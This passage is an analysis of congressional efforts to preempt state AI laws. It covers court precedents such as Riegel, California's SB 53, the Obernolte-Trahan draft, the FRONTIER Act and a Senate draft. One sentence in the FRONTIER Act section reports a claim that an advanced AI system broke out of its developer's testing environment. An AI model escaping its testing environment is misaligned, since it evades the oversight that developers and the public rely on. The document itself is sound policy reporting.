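Charles Riegel needed emergency surgery after a Medtronic catheter burst in his artery. He and his wife sued under New York common law for negligence and strict liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. A federal statute says that no state may impose a "requirement" on a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. It doesn't mention lawsuits. The Court nevertheless held that it blocked the Riegels' claims, in three steps:

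- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed and approved the catheter before sale, which meant that federal requirements applied to it.
- A verdict for the Riegels would mean that New York law demanded something more of the catheter. Legal Examiner quotes the crucial sentence: "Absent other indication, reference to a State’s ‘requirements’ includes its common-law duties."
- It made no difference that New York's duty of care covers products in general, since the Riegels were applying it to a medical device.

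SCOTUSblog's *More On The Decision in Riegel v. Medtronic* records that only Justice Ginsburg dissented. The ruling did not extend to devices that reached the market by a quicker route, as "substantially equivalent" to older ones. The Court had let patients sue over those devices in an earlier case, Medtronic v. Lohr, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of Drug and Medical Device Claims*.

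Six years before Riegel, a widower won under a differently worded statute. Jeanne Sprietsma died in a boating accident in 1995, and her husband sued the maker of the outboard motor, which had no propeller guard. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, Stevens (2002) wrote for a unanimous Court that the suit could proceed. The Federal Boat Safety Act stops states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differs from the federal rules. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court thought that "a law" suggests a particular enactment, which common law is not. The Act also had a savings clause, which said that complying with federal standards "does not relieve a person from liability at common law". The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it, but that did not block the suit either.

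In his closing questions, Issa suggested that common law would survive a federal statute unless Congress expressly overrode it. Frazier agreed, "absent very clear language". Riegel is a problem for both of them, because the medical-device statute never mentions common law, yet the single word "requirement" was enough to preempt common-law claims. Issa also said that Congress had never preempted state product liability laws, but it had done so for the makers of devices like Riegel's catheter. Johnson overstated his case too when he said that a moratorium would wipe out common law "in almost every scenario", since the result depends on the words Congress chooses.

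It is hard to say whether the House moratorium would have blocked Garcia's lawsuit. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban* quotes the moratorium's key phrase, "any law or regulation", which is closer to the wording of the boating statute than to that of the medical device statute. The moratorium also barred states from *enforcing* such laws, and a defender could argue that her lawsuit is not enforcement by a state. But it had no savings clause for common law, and its exceptions treated civil liability as a kind of requirement that a state might place on AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from Thierer's employer, the R Street Institute, says the ban would probably cover state laws imposing civil liability specifically on AI systems. Ordinary negligence isn't specific to AI, so Garcia's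 claim might have survived.

She would probably have had to litigate the point first, though. Richards warned that technology companies could raise a broad preemption law as a defense in every case, making lawsuits more expensive for years while courts worked out its limits. That expense would be a burden for a family suing a large company, even if the family eventually won. In Riegel, the FDA had at least examined the catheter before the Court took away the patient's claim. Under the moratorium, a chatbot company might have gained the same protection for a product that no federal agency had examined.

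A savings clause would remove much of the danger but perhaps not all of it. Car regulation is quite close to what Frazier wanted for AI, since federal law sets safety standards for how manufacturers build cars, states regulate how people drive them, and the federal statute has a savings clause for common law. Yet in Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court voted five to four to block a suit over a car without an airbag. The federal standard was designed to let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and the majority held that a savings clause does not protect a suit that conflicts with such a choice. If Congress wanted chatbot suits to survive federal safety standards, it would also have to consider this kind of conflict.

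Issa said the law did not need major changes when people who struck others went from walking to riding horses and then to driving cars. This is true of the basic duty not to injure people, but cars also led states to adopt driver's licenses, traffic codes and compulsory insurance. When Issa asked whether protecting common-law claims would be enough, Richards answered that states should also be free to experiment with their own laws.

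### Had Congress ever done this before?

Raskin said he liked patchworks, and that federalism is one. He pointed out that Congress did not abolish state laws on child labor or clean air before passing its own. When he asked Richards whether there was any precedent for banning state laws "while we think it over", with nothing to replace them, Richards couldn't think of one.

Thierer had cited a possible precedent in his written statement, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. For three years, the Act barred states and localities from introducing new taxes on internet access, as well as taxes that fell on the same online sale twice or treated online sales worse than others. Congress put no federal tax in their place and created a commission to study the question. The Act banned state action while Congress studied the issue, so the claim that there was no precedent is wrong if taken literally.

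The resemblance is limited, however. The Act left states free to collect their ordinary sales taxes and to regulate fraud, privacy and everything else online. States that already taxed internet access could continue. A state that cannot tax something can raise the revenue in other ways, but a person whose claim Congress has preempted may have no other remedy.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which Thierer cites in his footnotes, may be a better precedent. It barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services while Congress was dismantling its own controls on fares, because Congress wanted the market to set fares without state interference. But federal safety regulation of airlines continued. Neither law suspended the states' power to protect people from injury by a whole class of technology that had no federal safety rules, so Raskin seems to be right on that narrower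 point.

Congress repeatedly extended the internet tax ban and made it permanent in 2016, which should also worry anyone who expects a moratorium to be temporary. Deborah Ross suspected that some AI companies wanted preemption because they could then keep Congress from acting, which she said "isn't that hard to do".

### Brandeis and the laboratory

Raskin, Richards and Frazier all cited Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932). Brandeis wrote that a single courageous state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Frazier called the last phrase a forgotten part of the quotation and read it as a condition. He argued that a state's experiment must stay within its borders, and that a rule on training a frontier model can't.

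Richards quoted the whole Brandeis passage in his written testimony, including the warning that denying states the right to experiment could have "serious consequences to the nation". But he didn't explain how a state could experiment on a model that the whole country uses without affecting other states. The effects are easier to contain in the fields where he told Johnson that states should lead, such as employment and consumer protection.

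Frazier's reading is a little strained. Brandeis was describing an advantage of the federal system, not laying down a test that each state law must pass. Still, that advantage is smaller when a state's experiment affects everyone, so the phrase supports Frazier's argument about AI training but hardly supports it about the use of AI.

The case doesn't fit either side's argument well. Oklahoma had required a license to make and sell ice, which protected existing companies from newcomers like Liebmann. The Court struck the law down under the Fourteenth Amendment, and Brandeis objected to judges blocking state experiments. He did not address whether Congress may override those experiments under its power over interstate commerce. His passage gives Congress a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't limit its power to do so.

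### What Issa granted

Agreeing on the need for a federal law would not have settled what to put in it. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2025) wrote to the subcommittee about people whom an automated system denies a mortgage or medical care, and who often rely on common law to obtain justice. Safety rules for cars had not stifled innovation, it argued, but had made people trust the products. It asked Congress to require five things:

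- assessments of AI systems used in important decisions, so that people receive fair treatment
- notice to people when AI affects them
- a way for those harmed to seek redress
- privacy protections
- independent audits

Thierer wanted Congress to stop states from requiring some of the same things, particularly audits and assessments. The wider coalition has since taken a stricter position than Richards. In a July 2026 letter to a House Democratic commission on AI, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and its allies asked for mandatory bias testing and for legislation with no preemption language.

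Issa conceded more than his opening statement suggested he would, though he did not go nearly that far. He agreed with Lofgren that preemption without a federal solution would be unwelcome, and with Bray that injured people must be able to sue under state law if they can't under federal law. At the end he told the families that a new federal law should "in no way" stop the causes of action they might have. He also thanked Richards for warnings that he took as a reason for restraint. Four months earlier, Issa had voted for the House tax and spending bill, whose moratorium included neither federal AI rules nor a savings clause for common law.

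## What became of the California bills and the federal proposals?

On 29 September 2025, eleven days after the hearing, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the California bill on frontier models that several members had asked about. Two weeks later he vetoed the children's chatbot bill that Frazier had criticized. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least four more ways of overriding state AI laws, but Congress had passed none of them.

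### SB 53

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
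- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers

Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, and their model reports can be shorter. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 doesn't prescribe specific tests, and the state can't use it to stop a model's release.

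The state's previous attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. It would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern across the country, with the most demanding state bills failing and modest ones that mirror what the industry already does becoming law.

At the hearing, Lou Correa asked Frazier to look at SB 53, and Frazier called it the "least bad" state bill on AI development he had seen. He liked its whistleblower protections and its instruction to regulators to keep revisiting the definitions. Ted Lieu later asked Richards about the bill, but Richards had not studied it closely enough to discuss it under oath. Issa then pointed out that Frazier had studied it and was "quite favorable" to much of it, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript. Frazier also praised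 the disclosure rules, but he wanted Congress to adopt them instead of a state, and he preferred a federal whistleblower bill by Senator Chuck Grassley. Kiley named incident reporting and openness about safety protocols as the bill's "decent ideas."

Frazier's point that no lab can train a separate model for each state hardly applies to SB 53, which doesn't tell companies how to train models. His objection in principle, that AI development is a federal matter, still applies, but it is a weaker reason for Congress to hurry. SB 53 also has a small preemption clause that stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The legislature evidently saw some sense in the complaint about patchworks, at least within the state.

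The law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York adopted a similar one, and the Illinois legislature followed with SB 315, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. The three laws follow the same model, so the patchwork they form is mild. Thierer had warned of this pattern, in which California writes the first version and other states build on it.

### The children's chatbot bill and Colorado's law

Frazier's example of a bad California bill appears in the transcript as AB 1046. He must have meant AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, since his description fits it and the last two digits are reversed. Correa was also confused and asked whether he meant 1047.

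AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm, such as encouraging self-injury. These harms included putting a child's beliefs or preferences ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. Frazier asked who would then decide whether Santa is real for a seven-year-old, or settle questions of religion. He left out the part about safety, which was surely the main purpose. But the wording also covered accuracy on its own, and a chatbot that plays along about Santa puts a child's belief ahead of the facts. Dropping a few words from the bill could have solved this. Richards later told Eric Swalwell that chatbots had done "much, much worse" to children than discuss Santa.

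Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025 because he thought its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to banning minors from using these products. On the same day he signed SB 243, a milder bill that requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and requires their operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. It also lets people injured by a violation sue. California therefore regulated chatbots for children without adopting the clause that Frazier attacked.

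Thierer cited Colorado as a warning. Its 2024 law requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI, for example in hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Three weeks before the hearing, Governor Polis had signed a bill postponing the law from February to 30 June 2026. Colorado had not yet enforced it against anyone, so Thierer could cite the governor's regret and the expected costs but no record of actual harm. Supporters of preemption can cite the delay as a sign that Colorado passed a law it wasn't ready to apply, and opponents can cite it as a sign that a state can correct itself without Congress.

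### The defense bill and the executive order

Congressional Republicans tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that party leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that President Trump backed the idea online and wanted "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", in the defense bill or in a separate one. Scalise had not yet released any details, so it was unclear which state laws would survive or whether any federal rules would replace the rest.

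Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the plan "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's technology center told Quinlan that the plan had nothing to do with defense, and doubted it would overcome the opposition that had defeated the summer's moratorium. The plan did fail, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports.

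On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some of their money from BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in the same way. The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, but said the bill should not override state laws on child safety or on the states' own use of AI. It singled out Colorado's law as one that might force models to give false answers.

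The order suggested that these suits could argue, among other grounds, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Frazier had made much the same argument, and the Supreme Court's decision on California pork would pose the same difficulty for the government. The government would also have to defeat state laws one at a time. A threat to funding works faster, because a legislature may drop a bill rather than test whether the threat is lawful. At a House hearing in January 2026, Democrats criticized Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, over the administration's campaign against state rules, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*.

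### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The first detailed bipartisan proposal came on 4 June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It included some of what supporters and opponents of preemption had each asked for at the hearing, but the Institute for Law & AI gives a different account of its origin. According to the institute, Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, prompted her to act.

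Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment: choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate anything that happens on or after deployment, including how companies offer or use a product built on a model. Generally applicable laws and common-law remedies would also still apply. The section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

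This is almost the same line Frazier had proposed between development and use. It would not have given Thierer everything he wanted, because a state could still require an employer to audit its hiring software for bias. California could also pass AB 1064 again, since that bill was about offering a product to children.

The draft would put a good deal in place of the state laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes these main parts:

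- CAISI, the federal AI standards center, would get a permanent legal basis and an authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. It could also pay technical experts more than the usual government scale.
- Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The deadlines for reporting incidents are the same as in SB 53.
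- Auditors licensed by CAISI would check whether developers follow their frameworks, and also whether the frameworks are good enough.
- AI workers who report violations of federal law would have protection from retaliation.

SB 53 does not require outside audits, so on this point the federal rules would be stricter than the California law they would displace. The draft also gives CAISI licensing powers and funding, both of which Thierer's plan had left rather vague. But Lofgren's worry about a weakened NIST would remain until Congress appropriated the funds.

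Nothing in section 121 delays the preemption, so it would begin when the bill became law. Developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor, and both the preemption and the audit section would expire after three years. States would lose their rules for all three years, with audits in place for only about two of them.

The draft preempts state rules on developing *any* AI model, but its framework and audit duties apply only to frontier developers. If a state had special rules for building a small medical model, the draft would preempt them, and no federal framework or audit duty would replace them. Lieu had told Thierer that Congress was "not going to preempt with nothing", but the draft comes close to doing that for smaller models.

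It's unclear which California laws the draft would preempt. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new model when they release it, so a court might treat the requirement as a rule about deployment rather than development. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office said the draft would preempt part of a law on watermarks and AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the bill does not distinguish from preemption. AB 2013 tells companies what to disclose about training rather than how to train, so the sponsors evidently read "development" broadly, though courts could read it differently.

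Section 121 of the draft preserves common-law remedies, as Hank Johnson had wanted any preemption law to do, but this applies only to Section 121 itself. The section on auditors gives them immunity under federal and state law if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A victim's family could still sue the developer, but an auditor who carelessly approved a dangerous model would owe them nothing, so auditors would lose one of the usual reasons to be careful.

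Most of the early criticism was about preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The House Democrats' own AI commission complained that the draft did not "meet the enormity" of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House, by contrast, had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and days earlier Trump had signed an order setting up only voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. With opposition from industry as well, many observers thought the draft unlikely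 to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split off the part on frontier models, revised it, and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

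The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. It would have to publish a framework and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion, and licensed assessors would also judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Counting spending covers a laboratory that trains enormous models before it has many customers, which SB 53's revenue test could treat as small. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, whereas SB 53 gives California no such power.

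The preemption clause is narrower than it was in June. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, which BillTrack50 summarizes as risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' AI systems. Two of these exceptions cover subjects that Trump's December order had told his advisers to leave to the states.

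The word "new" could be read two ways. SB 53 survives if it means obligations created after the bill becomes law, but most of it would probably be preempted if "new" means obligations beyond the federal ones. The second reading better fits the sponsors' goal of "a uniform national standard", but the bill's definitions don't explain the word. Although the title refers to frontier models, the clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state might therefore be unable to demand safety reports from a developer too small for the federal rules to cover.

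The preemption clause covers any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", and in *Riegel* the word "requirement" was enough to block common-law claims. The June draft's exceptions mentioned common law, but the clause's exceptions no longer do. They still exempt "generally applicable" requirements that don't target AI developers, and ordinary negligence fits that description. A suit like Megan Garcia's would probably be safe for that reason, and also because it would concern a minor. Restoring the June wording would still be simple and safer.

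The changes won over some critics, including Nat Purser of AVERI, who had had concerns about the June version. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Carson's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, seemed less enthusiastic and headlined its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

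LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, not to Judiciary, although Issa had opened his hearing by promising that markups would soon follow. The other attempts to preempt state laws came from House leaders, the White House and the Senate rather than from his subcommittee.

### The Senate draft and the midterms

In September 2026, Ted Cruz, the main Senate sponsor of the 2025 moratorium, was negotiating a Senate bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but also create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a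 model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

This was very different from the moratorium, and stricter than anything the witnesses had proposed at Issa's hearing. Thierer had wanted "light touch" rules rather than a federal veto over releases. But the senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or how much power the government should have. They had not published a text either, so the families from the hearing could not know whether the new duty of care would add to their rights under state law or replace them. Cruz had already canceled one committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

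Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed will expire then, including the FRONTIER Act. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and Democrats will chair the committees that decide whether it gets a vote. Republicans will lose the chairs of Issa's subcommittee and Cruz's Commerce Committee.

A moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 now has very little chance of passing, but Democrats are not united against preemption. Trahan and two other Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Klobuchar was negotiating a bill that would override state laws. Democrats disagree less about preemption itself than about how much protection Congress should provide in exchange and whether states may add to it. House plans from November 2026 would set the kind of federal floor that California's privacy agency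 had asked for, leaving stronger state laws in place.

Trump would still have to sign any resulting bill, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the election, but noted the same obstacle. A federal floor would let California set stricter rules, which is hard to reconcile with the single national standard Trump had demanded a year earlier.
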